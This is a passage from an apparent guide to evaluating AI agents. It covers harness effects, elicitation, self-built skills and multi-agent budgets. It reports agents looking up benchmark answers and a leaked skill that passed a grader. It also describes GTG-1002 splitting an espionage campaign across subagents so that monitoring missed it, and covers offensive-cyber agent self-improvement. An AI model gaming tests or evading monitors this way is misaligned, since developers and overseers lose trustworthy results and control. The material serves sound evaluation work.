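reliability = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₘₕ/h + Vₘₜ/t + Vᵣ/(h·t))

Vₘ is the variance between models, which the tester wants to detect. Vₘₕ is the variance from models suiting some harnesses better than others, and Vₘₜ is the same for tasks. Vᵣ is the remaining variance, including luck. The harness effect doesn't appear because a harness that raises every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking.

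Take invented variances of 4 for models, 2 for model by harness, 3 for model by task and 6 for the remainder. With 100 tasks and one harness, reliability is

4 / (4 + 2 + 0.03 + 0.06) = 4 / 6.09 ≈ 0.66

With the same tasks in three harnesses, it is

4 / (4 + 0.67 + 0.03 + 0.02) ≈ 4 / 4.72 ≈ 0.85

The second design does better because it uses more harnesses, not because it has three times as many runs. Thirty-three tasks in each of three harnesses would give 0.83 with about as many runs as the original test. Three hundred tasks in one harness would still give only 0.66, and even an unlimited number would give 4/6, or 0.67. Once there are a hundred tasks, nearly all the remaining error comes from testing the models in only one harness.

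Real leaderboards have the same problem. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, published in October 2026, Hardy, Azam and colleagues applied this theory to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Most of the data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the rest came from Shi and colleagues' Harbor-Index collection. On the nine leaderboard benchmarks, the reliability of the model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised any benchmark's reliability by at most 0.097, and Online Mind2Web's from 0.148 to 0.153.

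The same leaderboards ranked complete agents very reliably (0.935 to 0.994), because the fit between model and harness no longer counts as error.

Hardy and colleagues also measured directly whether two harnesses would rank the same models in the same order. This "inter-scaffold reliability" was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, though the second figure is very imprecise (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). Each leaderboard benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and many combinations of model and harness were missing, so the data are much better evidence of the general problem than of its size on any one benchmark.

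Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks also helps when ranking models on agent work in general. The researchers projected that the same number of tasks would give a reliability of about 0.44 on one benchmark and 0.75 across nine. About 14 tasks per benchmark would reach 0.71 for about $8,000, whereas the full set of tests cost more than $47,000. These savings assume that the models being compared differ about as much as those on the leaderboard. If they differ less, Vₘ is smaller and every design becomes less reliable.

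### Whether measured safety moves too

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models directly and through three harnesses. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether the models refused harmful requests but not harmless ones. Across 60,112 answers, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in a ReAct loop and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticized the first draft. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences under two percentage points as negligible, and the differences for both of these harnesses were below that threshold.

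The remaining harness lowered the rate to 68.6%. It used map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call and combines the answers. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the calls that handled the parts rarely included the answer options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing a question from multiple choice to open-ended could move its safety score by about 5 to 20 points, in part because the two forms need different scoring methods. Much of the apparent loss of safety may therefore come from the harness changing the test.

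The averages also don't show how much the effect differs between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that measured the effect on one of these models and assumed it was the same for the other would have gotten the direction wrong. Gringras concludes that each combination of model and harness needs its own safety test.

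These results don't cover most of what people fear from agents, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company. The models only answered questions, and had at most a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. OpenAI's preliminary finding is that its production setup could cut attacks more than 100-fold, so harness effects on behaviour may not be as small as the pooled effects on answers.

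### Deciding how hard to try

The harness effect cancels out when models are ranked, but it fully affects the result when a developer compares a score with a fixed danger threshold. The evaluator then needs to measure something close to the model's best performance, and has to decide which harnesses to use, how much to tune them and how much computing power to allow.

A vendor's own harness is not reliably the best one for its model. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by eight points on the third, and Codex was never the best harness for GPT. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the vendor harnesses with METR's own general-purpose ones on time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks the agent completes about half the time. When the results were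 repeatedly resampled, Claude Code came out ahead for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex came out ahead for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Harnesses written for a particular kind of task have done better. Kapoor and colleagues found that one designed for reproducing research papers beat a general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons, and a specialized coding harness won 11 of 12. An evaluator looking for a dangerous capability should probably try a simple loop, the vendor's harness and one built for the task. Starace argues that testing even one alternative takes little effort and can show whether a score changes much with the harness.

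Tuning a harness can matter even more than the initial choice of harness. Starace cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Unequal tuning can also distort a comparison. According to Starace, METR's original study of time horizons spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and less on the others. That is defensible if the aim is to find out what those two models can do, but it could favour them in a ranking.

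In 2024, METR published guidelines that give a procedure for tuning agents. The evaluator improves the agent on practice tasks, then measures it on separate test tasks. Failures with a simple general fix, such as a broken tool or a refusal, are called "spurious", and the evaluator repairs them even during the final test. The evaluator may work on "real" failures, which are failures of reasoning or knowledge, only during practice. METR described the guidelines as informed guesswork that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. They were also written when evaluators might have to fine-tune a model just to make it use tools properly.

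Separate practice tasks are still important, especially for anyone who tries several harnesses and reports the best. Even if five harnesses are equally good, one will score highest by chance, and that score will overstate how good it is. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring it on another removes this bias.

How much effort to put into elicitation depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that elicitation should match the resources of the people in its threat scenarios. The policy mentions fine-tuning, multiple agents and whatever tools would help most. The reviewers approved of the principle but wanted the developer to specify those resources. Without that information, nobody can check whether a week of tuning was enough.

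METR's 2026 comparison shows a practical way to test whether a computing budget is large enough. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. The researcher plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, to see whether the curve levelled off before the limit. Opus in Claude Code was still improving, so the researcher ran it again with 32 million tokens. Its time horizon barely changed, which suggested that the first budget had been adequate.

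Higher spending often doesn't improve results, so an evaluator can't assume that the most expensive setup is the strongest. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On the command-line tasks that Li and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% in the PI harness at $4.66 per task, but 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task.

Outsiders often have to take some of this on trust. METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation setup is only a claim about a testing configuration. NIST, the US standards agency, has started to address this in a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took public comments on it until March 2026.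 One of those comments, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, praises the draft for treating the harness, the budget and the stopping rule as settings of the test.

### Signs of under-elicitation in transcripts

The transcript, which records what the agent did during a run, often shows whether a low score came from the model's lack of ability or from a problem with the test. METR's 2024 list of warning signs is still useful: the agent refuses the task, waits for an approval that nobody will give, tries to use a tool it doesn't have, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. If an agent fails even on easy tasks, or follows instructions worse than an older model, evaluators should suspect the setup first.

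Such problems persist in newer agents. In METR's 2026 tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. The scoring code had also rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. The researcher found this error by reading the runs where a vendor harness had done surprisingly badly.

Li and colleagues found failures that would be easy to mistake for a lack of ability. In PI, 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. OpenHands stopped 55 runs because the agent kept repeating a failed action. In 48 of those, Kimi K3 was trying to edit a file but left out the text to write. On one task, Kimi had already completed its design when OpenHands stopped it. The same design passed in two other harnesses, so the score of zero in OpenHands is weak evidence about whether Kimi can write the program.

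These problems are common enough to affect overall results. Kapoor and colleagues studied three benchmarks and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had hit an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those tasks would have failed even without the obstacle. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found refusals and faulty tool use when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts.

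Few teams can read that many transcripts by hand, so evaluators increasingly use language models to search them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has used such tools to find cheating, which inflates scores. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents looking up a benchmark's answers online, and they discarded one harness because its built-in examples included questions from the test. Evaluators who search only for unfair failures would miss these problems and push scores upward.

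How to handle a spurious failure depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the pipeline agent hangs on a command in production, that night's data doesn't load, so evaluators testing the product should count the hang as a failure. If they are testing what the same model could do for an attacker, they should add a time limit and rerun the task, because an attacker would do the same.

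## Testing agents with the tools and skills they have made

An evaluator can't tell from the pipeline agent's record whether its 40 tools have improved its work. The agent may finish more jobs than it did at first because the tools help, because it has notes on which suppliers are difficult, or because the suppliers now send cleaner files. The evaluator can separate these explanations by giving the same jobs to copies of the agent with different subsets of its tools and notes.

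### Build, freeze and transfer

1. Run a newly installed agent, with an empty library, on the test tasks. Wipe whatever it saves after each run.
2. Let another new copy work through separate practice tasks, saving whatever tools, notes and settings it wants.
3. Freeze the result by copying all of it, and restore that copy before every later run.
4. Run the agent with its frozen state on the test tasks, which it has not seen.
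5. Remove the library, leave the notes and settings, and run the test tasks again.
6. Give the library alone to a fresh agent, and then to an agent with a weaker model.

Without the third step, the agent would keep learning during the test, and earlier tasks would help it with later ones. The agent can still write throwaway scripts in every condition, so the comparisons measure the value of saved tools, not tool-making in general.

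Here are invented results for the pipeline agent on 100 jobs.

| Setup | Jobs completed | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Empty start | 60 | Nothing yet: this is the baseline |
| All frozen state | 72 | Against the empty start, the effect of everything the agent built (+12) |
| Frozen state without the library | 64 | Against all frozen state, the effect of the tools (8 jobs lost) |
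| Fresh agent with the library only | 69 | Against the empty start, what the tools are worth without the builder's notes (+9) |
| Weaker model, empty start | 41 | Nothing yet: this is the weaker model's baseline |
| Weaker model with the library | 55 | Against its own baseline, how far the tools make up for a weaker model (+14) |

If the fresh agent had stayed at 60, the tools would be useful only alongside the builder's notes, perhaps because the tools' instructions are poor. With one attempt at each of 100 jobs, a gap of eight could easily be luck, so a real test would repeat the runs. Chance also affects what the agent builds, so a claim about what such agents usually build needs evidence from several libraries.

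Building tools and skills uses computing power, and the agent might have gained as much by using that power another way. A fair baseline therefore gives an agent that starts without self-made tools or skills the same number of extra tokens for longer runs or repeated attempts.

A library can also fail because the agent picks the wrong tool from it. To check for this, the evaluator can put the right tool in the prompt and see whether the score recovers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared published skills that looked relevant to the same task in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. In 23% of comparisons, a lower-ranked skill did better than the one that looked most relevant. Ranking the skills by whether they covered the operations the task required raised the top-ranked skill's pass rate by about four to six points.

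In the transfer step too, it matters which agent receives the tool. Cheng and colleagues gave the same human-written skills to nine combinations of model and harness, and on 32 of 87 tasks the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Chance could explain some of these reversals, but a tool's failure to help one agent is still weak evidence that the tool is bad. For the pipeline agent's tools, the finance agent is the most useful recipient to test because it already takes tools from the shared package store.

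### How leakage shows

If a practice task is too similar to a test task, the agent can save the answer instead of a method. Splitting the tasks at random doesn't prevent this. If files from one supplier appear in both sets, a date reader with that supplier's column names hard-coded would look like a general tool. It is safer to split by supplier, or to test only on files that arrived after the practice phase.

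*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen et al., 2026), a benchmark for measuring whether skills help, reports a clear case of leakage. On a task about fixing a web application's visual stability, an agent wrote a skill inside the same sandbox that the benchmark would later grade. The skill named the faulty components, listed every page element that the grader checks and gave an order for the repairs. Agents that used it passed every time, while agents with the human-written skill, which gave only general guidance and measuring tools, never passed. The scores alone would have made the leaked skill look like one of the best in the study.

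Evaluators can also apply the benchmark's rules for human authors to an agent's library. A skill may not contain file names from a particular task, the exact commands that solve it, or values taken from the task or its tests. Evaluators can find the obvious violations by reading the library. To find the rest, they can change the file names and numbers in the test tasks and run them again, since a general tool should still work, unlike a saved answer. A large gain on test tasks that resemble the practice tasks, with almost none on the others, is also a warning sign.

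### Skills written before the work

SkillsBench also provides the strongest evidence that agents do worse with skills they wrote themselves. For each of 87 tasks, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills. This table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Harness and model | No skills | Agent-written skills | Human-written skills |
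|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents' own skills cost them 8.1 to 11.5 points, while the human-written ones added 18.2 to 24.8.

An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, reported a much smaller average loss of about 1.3 points. In that version, the agent wrote down the procedures it thought relevant and then solved the task in the same run, so it still had everything it had worked out while writing. In the later version, the solver receives the skill files but none of the writer's reasoning, which better tests whether a skill is useful to anyone except its author. The later version also uses newer models and a slightly different set of tasks, so the new design may not explain all of the difference in the results.

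Li, Chen and colleagues read a small sample of the runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of the 12 they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened or mentioned the skills, so those runs don't show whether the skills were any good. In Claude Code, the writer and the solver shared a single trial, and on one task writing the skills used up the whole trial. The writer had produced a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade solving the task.

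Some skills caused errors directly. One stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the solvers that followed it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption. But the benchmark's maintainers later changed the grader to also accept the millimetre reading, so the example is weaker evidence than it first appears.

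These losses therefore measure the whole system for writing, finding and using skills. They are the right measure for a company that plans to deploy that system, but they are much less informative about the quality of the skills themselves. The gains from human-written skills are also close to a best case, because the benchmark included only tasks that its reviewers considered much easier with skills and drew its skills from the top quarter by quality.

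*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), a benchmark in investment management, gave a milder result. It set agents tasks such as building a portfolio or estimating its losses in a crisis, and scored them from 0 to 1. Human-written packages of documents and tools raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528. When the agents wrote their own skills first, the average was 0.371, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the median run used about twice as many tokens. The agents had only 12 turns to write the skills, load them and solve the task.

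*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports the same 17,820 runs and adds new conditions, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence on the main comparison. The new conditions separate the human-written documents from the executable tools that came with them. Documents alone added 0.056 and tools alone added 0.195. Agents in the self-written condition could write documents but had no executable scripts. Their poor result is therefore good evidence against hastily written instructions but little evidence about self-built tools, which might have helped more.

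The human-written documents also had a leakage problem. On one subtask, agents had to name the main risks in a portfolio, and the document listed the four labels that the grader would accept. The grader required an exact match, so an agent could gain points by learning the labels. When Bek and colleagues corrected the scoring, the gain from human-written skills on this subtask fell from 0.376 to 0.079 for the six models that ran without serious faults.

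The follow-up also includes a smaller experiment with four models, in which the harness no longer cut long documents short. Self-written skills raised the score by 0.039, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.064, but human-written documents still beat them by 0.066. So agents can benefit somewhat from writing their own instructions, at least when they can read all of them. The experiment did not cover skills that an agent keeps, tests and corrects over many tasks, as the pipeline agent does.

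### Skills written after a success

In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent first attempted 75 SkillsBench tasks without skills. When it had a successful run, it turned that run into a skill and attempted the same task five more times with the skill available. The average score was 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with human-written skills and 85.2% with the agent's own.

Those three figures cover only the 47 tasks for which the agent produced a usable skill. On all 75, it scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with its own and 59.7% with human-written ones, which reverses the ranking of the last two. The agent's own-skills score counts the 28 missing tasks as zero, but this doesn't affect the comparison with the baseline, because the agent without skills must also have scored zero on them. Its 74.9% on the other 47 tasks, combined with zero on these 28, gives the reported baseline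 of 47.0%.

The same arithmetic gives a score of about 24% on the 28 tasks with human-written skills. The agent's own skills made it more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, while human-written skills also let it do some tasks it had never managed.

Retesting on the same task is a serious weakness because, as Lin, Li and colleagues admit, it may exaggerate the gain. They inspected all 50 skill packages and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run. On a second benchmark with 100 task instances, the agent completed 43 without skills, 48 with its own and 72 with human-written skills. With one attempt at each instance, the gain of five from its own skills could easily be chance.

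The researchers also gave the skills to Hermes, an agent with a different harness but the same model. Its score on all 75 tasks rose from 37.2% to 51.9%, slightly more than with human-written skills. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from the skill files rather than from anything else the first agent had stored. Hermes was tested on the same tasks the skills were made from, so the result doesn't show whether they help on new ones. Skills made by Codex did not help Hermes.

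MUSE-Autoskill can test skills and revise those that fail. But only about four of the 50 packages (8%) contained tests, so unit testing can't explain much of the gain. For most skills, the main evidence of quality was that the procedure had worked once, which isn't always enough. In a heating-control task, the agent saved a calibration routine that had succeeded in a noisy simulator, and its success rate fell from 80% to 20%.

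Live-SWE-agent makes and revises tools within one task and then discards them, which avoids the problem of retesting. Xia and colleagues compared it with the simple harness it started from on 500 software problems. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the share solved rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and three other models gained 3.2 to 3.4 points each. All four models improved, so the gain is probably real, though small.

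It is less clear that the tools caused the improvement. On a sample of 50 problems, Xia and colleagues' agent solved 62% without making tools, 64% when its first prompt encouraged tool-making, and 76% when a reminder after every step also asked it to reflect on its progress. The number of tools per problem rose only slightly between the last two setups, from 2.92 to 3.28. The reminder may have led to better tools, or reflection may have helped by itself. A fourth setup that asked for reflection without mentioning tools could have separated these explanations. The increase from 64% to 76% is also a difference of only six problems.

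The weakest model tested, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. This shows that it was bad at making tools, but it might still have been able to use tools made by a stronger model.

The largest gains come from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents edit their own harness. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with a fixed agent making all the changes, and again with each new agent built only from the latest one. Both variants did worse, which suggests that self-modification and the archive of earlier agents each contributed.

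Agents with higher benchmark scores are more likely to become parents, so the best final score may partly reflect luck and features that suit that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report that the features also helped with other models and benchmarks, which is better evidence of a general improvement. The starting harness was also minimal and left a lot of room to improve, so an agent that starts with a good commercial harness might gain much less.

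### Why the results differ

SkillsBench and MUSE-Autoskill both tested Codex with GPT-5.5. Its score fell by 11.3 points with skills that an agent wrote before attempting the task, but rose by 2.7 with skills drawn from its own successful runs. The two studies used somewhat different tasks and supplied the skills in different ways, but the most likely explanation for the gap is when the skills were written. After a success, an agent can describe what worked instead of guessing which details will matter.

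Feedback from outside the agent plays a part in all the positive results. Live-SWE-agent runs each tool on the problem it is solving and can then revise the tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine gets benchmark scores. In MUSE-Autoskill, the tasks without a usable skill were the ones on which the agent had never scored, which suggests that the benchmark's grades effectively determined which runs were saved. The pipeline agent has no grader to check whether last night's load was correct. If it saves a tool after a load that only looked successful, it may do no better than the agents that wrote their skills in advance.

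None of these studies settles whether a library built on one set of tasks helps with different ones, which is the main question for an agent that has been working for months. SkillsBench and MUSE-Autoskill both test a skill on the task that prompted it. Live-SWE-agent keeps nothing between tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, but it changes the harness instead of collecting a library. An evaluator judging the pipeline agent should therefore run the full procedure on the company's own jobs rather than assume a gain or a loss from the published averages.

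### Letting a dangerous capability grow

A dangerous-capability evaluation that always starts with an empty disk can miss what an attacker's agent would do after a week of preparation. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an agent could improve with a fixed computing budget and no help from people or stronger models. The agent used an open model from 2024. It practiced on 54 security puzzles from a competition for high school students and was tested on another 36.

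The researchers tried five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more steps per attempt, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, further training on its own successful runs, and a redesigned workflow. The original agent solved an average of 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. The best method raised this to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. It used eight hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost less than $36.

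Part of that increase comes from counting a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. This is the right way to count for an attacker who can retry without consequences, but not for one who gets a single chance because a failed attempt locks an account or alerts the defenders. Wei and colleagues therefore report the two situations separately. The largest gains came where the agent could retry, and the best method there was rewriting the prompt after each failure. Where the agent had only one chance, it had to improve in advance on the practice puzzles, which also worked but used much more of the budget for a smaller gain.

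The model is now old and the puzzles were easy, so the scores are weak evidence of the danger from current agents, but the method is still useful. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped. They separate the computing power an attacker uses to prepare from the power used during the attack, and an agent that builds tools needs a budget for each. The agent in the study did not build a library of tools, so an evaluator should treat saved tools as a sixth kind of improvement that the results don't cover.

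The evaluator could let the agent build a library of tools and skills on practice tasks with budgets of, say, one, ten and 100 million tokens, then freeze each library and test all three on unseen tasks. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it would be premature to claim that the agent lacks the capability.

The transfer to a weaker model matters more here than in an ordinary product test. A developer can restrict access to its strongest model, but it can't easily control a tool once someone has copied it. If the tool lets a weak, freely available model complete a dangerous task, restricting the strong model no longer prevents the harm. The SkillsBench results suggest that human-written skills can make up for some difference in ability on ordinary work. In OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of attempts with these skills, while GLM 5.1 passed 32.7% without them, though GLM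 was much better when neither model had skills. The same may not hold for dangerous tasks, but an evaluator can test it directly.

### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose that the pipeline agent spends 500,000 tokens writing and testing a tool, and that the tool saves 20,000 tokens each time the agent uses it. The tool has paid for itself after

500,000 / 20,000 = 25 uses

A test that used the tool ten times would show a net loss of 300,000 tokens, but over 200 uses the tool would save a net 3.5 million tokens.

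The real break-even point is often later, because an agent with a library has to check what is in it even when no tool applies. Say that checking costs 1,000 tokens per task and that the tool is useful in one task out of four. The average saving is then

20,000 / 4 − 1,000 = 4,000 tokens per task

and the agent needs 125 tasks to recover the cost. A test of 50 tasks, which is a long test by current standards, would still show a loss of 300,000 tokens.

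Self-made skills can lower or raise an agent's token use. In MUSE-Autoskill, creating a skill took a median of 364,000 tokens, and a median run then used 499,000 tokens instead of 579,000. At a saving of about 80,000 tokens per run, the skill saves more tokens than it took to create by the fifth use. Codex's self-made skills more than halved its running time but raised its median use from 325,000 tokens to 922,000. They would never save tokens overall, although a user who cares mostly about speed might still want them.

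A short test can also completely hide an agent's ability to build tools. If an agent knows it has only ten tasks, it is sensible not to build a tool that needs 25 uses to be worthwhile, so the evaluator will see it make no tools. If the harness requires it to build anyway, and building and the task share one budget, the agent may use up the budget before it finishes the task. The finance benchmark's limit of 12 turns probably had some of this effect.

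Current scores can similarly undervalue harness changes, because a change that does little now may make later improvements easier. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which for this reason evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. In figures that Xia and colleagues collected for 60 software problems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% after 512 hours of searching, and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3% after 1,231 hours. The newer system solved only two more problems, but it searched for less than half as long.

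An evaluator should therefore set a separate budget for building tools, report the resources used for building separately from those needed for each later use, and state how many uses the result assumes. For the pipeline agent, the company can take that number from its logs. The date reader would reach 25 uses in less than a month if the agent used it every night, while a tool for one supplier's annual report would take 25 years.

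## Testing agents that start other agents

The pipeline agent can split a large job among up to eight subagents. Evaluators have to decide whose work to score, how much the whole group may spend, how many levels of delegation to allow, and whether the agents may share findings. Evaluators who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Whose work counts

If the claim is about what the pipeline agent can do, its subagents' work counts towards its score, because the company gets the finished job whichever agent did it. Subagents' work also counts in a dangerous-capability evaluation, since an attacker can use subagents too. In a ranking of models, however, an agent that hands the hard part of a task to a subagent running a stronger model would get credit for that model's ability. The evaluator can require every subagent to run the model under test, or give all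 the candidates the same subagent model and report that the ranking partly measures how well each one delegates.

Harm should also count against the parent, even if no single agent did anything that looks harmful. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to break an espionage campaign into innocent-looking pieces, then had separate subagents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring did not stop it. A grader who reads eight subagents' transcripts one at a time could also miss the harm and pass all eight, so someone also has to grade their combined effect.

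A team's score does not show whether a particular model is a good team member. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models by putting each in a small team with a scripted teammate that could cause trouble, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut. They scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone when it had all the facts. Every model did well when the scripted teammate caused no trouble, and scored between 20.2 and 46.6 points lower when it did. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and of reporting misconduct. But models that did well on these tests with one difficult teammate could fail in larger teams, so a good result from a pair of agents is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a team of eight.

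### One budget for the whole team

A token limit that applies only to the parent doesn't limit total use, because the parent can pass work to subagents. The budget has to cover every agent, including any that review or merge results, and every attempt the team discards. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources to record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No comparison can equalize all six, so the evaluator should declare, before seeing any results, which ones to match.

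Messages between agents can use a surprising share of the budget. Suppose that K agents answer a question over T rounds, and that from the second round on, each agent reads the others' latest answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the same tokens would pay for

k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

separate attempts by a single agent, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 10 + 10 = 20. Comparing this team with one answer from one agent gives the team 20 times the tokens, and even a comparison with five answers gives it four times as many.

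*PACE* also has a rule that a team's gain counts only if the team beats a single-agent baseline that used at least as much of the matched resources. The gain is ruled out if a baseline that used no more than the team does as well, and any other result leaves the question open. In an audit of nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one quick answer from a single agent, and in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single agent was allowed several attempts. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for a team with fixed roles. The team's lead was small enough to be chance when both sides made the same number of model calls, and the team only tied when it used two to three times the computing power.

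An evaluator should test a team of agents with several total budgets, because a team that does poorly with a small budget could do well with a larger one. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) studied agents playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. On two of the games, five communicating agents with a full budget each did better than five independent agents, and better than one agent with five times the budget. When the five had to share a single agent's budget, they did worse than the single agent.

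Reporting tokens per agent can also mislead. In the software projects studied in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), that figure was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew.

### Anthropic's 45-agent experiment

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) shows how much the boundary can change a result. The researchers started 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and all could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, the researchers ran independent agents in parallel and assigned each one a section of code.

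The team found 266 vulnerabilities using about 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using about 6.5 million. But roughly half of the team's findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. The table shows how the comparison changes after adjusting for these differences.

| What the comparison holds equal | Team | Independent agents | Team's advantage |
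|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 266 found | 21 found | 12.7 times |
| Tokens | 9.9 per million | 3.2 per million | 3.0 times |
| Tokens, counting only core directories | About 4.9 per million | 3.2 per million | About 1.5 times |

The last row is calculated as if "roughly half" meant exactly half, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure. The row also includes all 27 million tokens the team used, although the team used some of them to search elsewhere. It is weak evidence either way about whether communication made the agents more efficient.

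The last row is the relevant comparison for someone choosing how to scan an assigned piece of code. Attackers can search wherever they like, so the full 266 is the better guide to what they could find in these projects. Neither figure isolates the effect of working as a team, because the team could communicate and choose where to look, while the independent agents could do neither. A third group that could search anywhere but not communicate would have separated the two effects.

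The team found 266 vulnerabilities of its own but missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, leaving only 12 findings in common. So even a very productive team's results do not show the limit of what a model can find.

The team's agents also built tools for themselves as they worked and learned to specialize in particular kinds of vulnerability discovery. Anthropic expects such specialization to beat uncoordinated search in future, but the experiment did not measure how much the tools or the specialization contributed. An evaluator could measure this by freezing the tools, as with a single agent's library, and giving them to a new team and separately to a lone agent. If the lone agent did nearly as well per token as the team, most of the benefit would come from the tools rather than the teamwork.

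### When more agents help and when they hurt

Vulnerability search suits a team because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work, which isn't true of every task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the total number of steps equal. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The financial work could be divided into separate searches, but the Minecraft tasks often took only a few steps that had to happen in order, and teams used up their budgets discussing things that a single agent could look up.

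Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. They estimated that threshold from 2025 AI models, using a statistical model that explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to test a team of agents today.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that team size matters as much as the number of agents. The researchers gave 100 agents 12 hours on each of 12 difficult tasks, such as writing faster code for graphics processors, and an automatic scorer kept the best result. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

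A short calculation explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ · a(N)

where a(N) is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best scores are

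100 agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7

10 teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1

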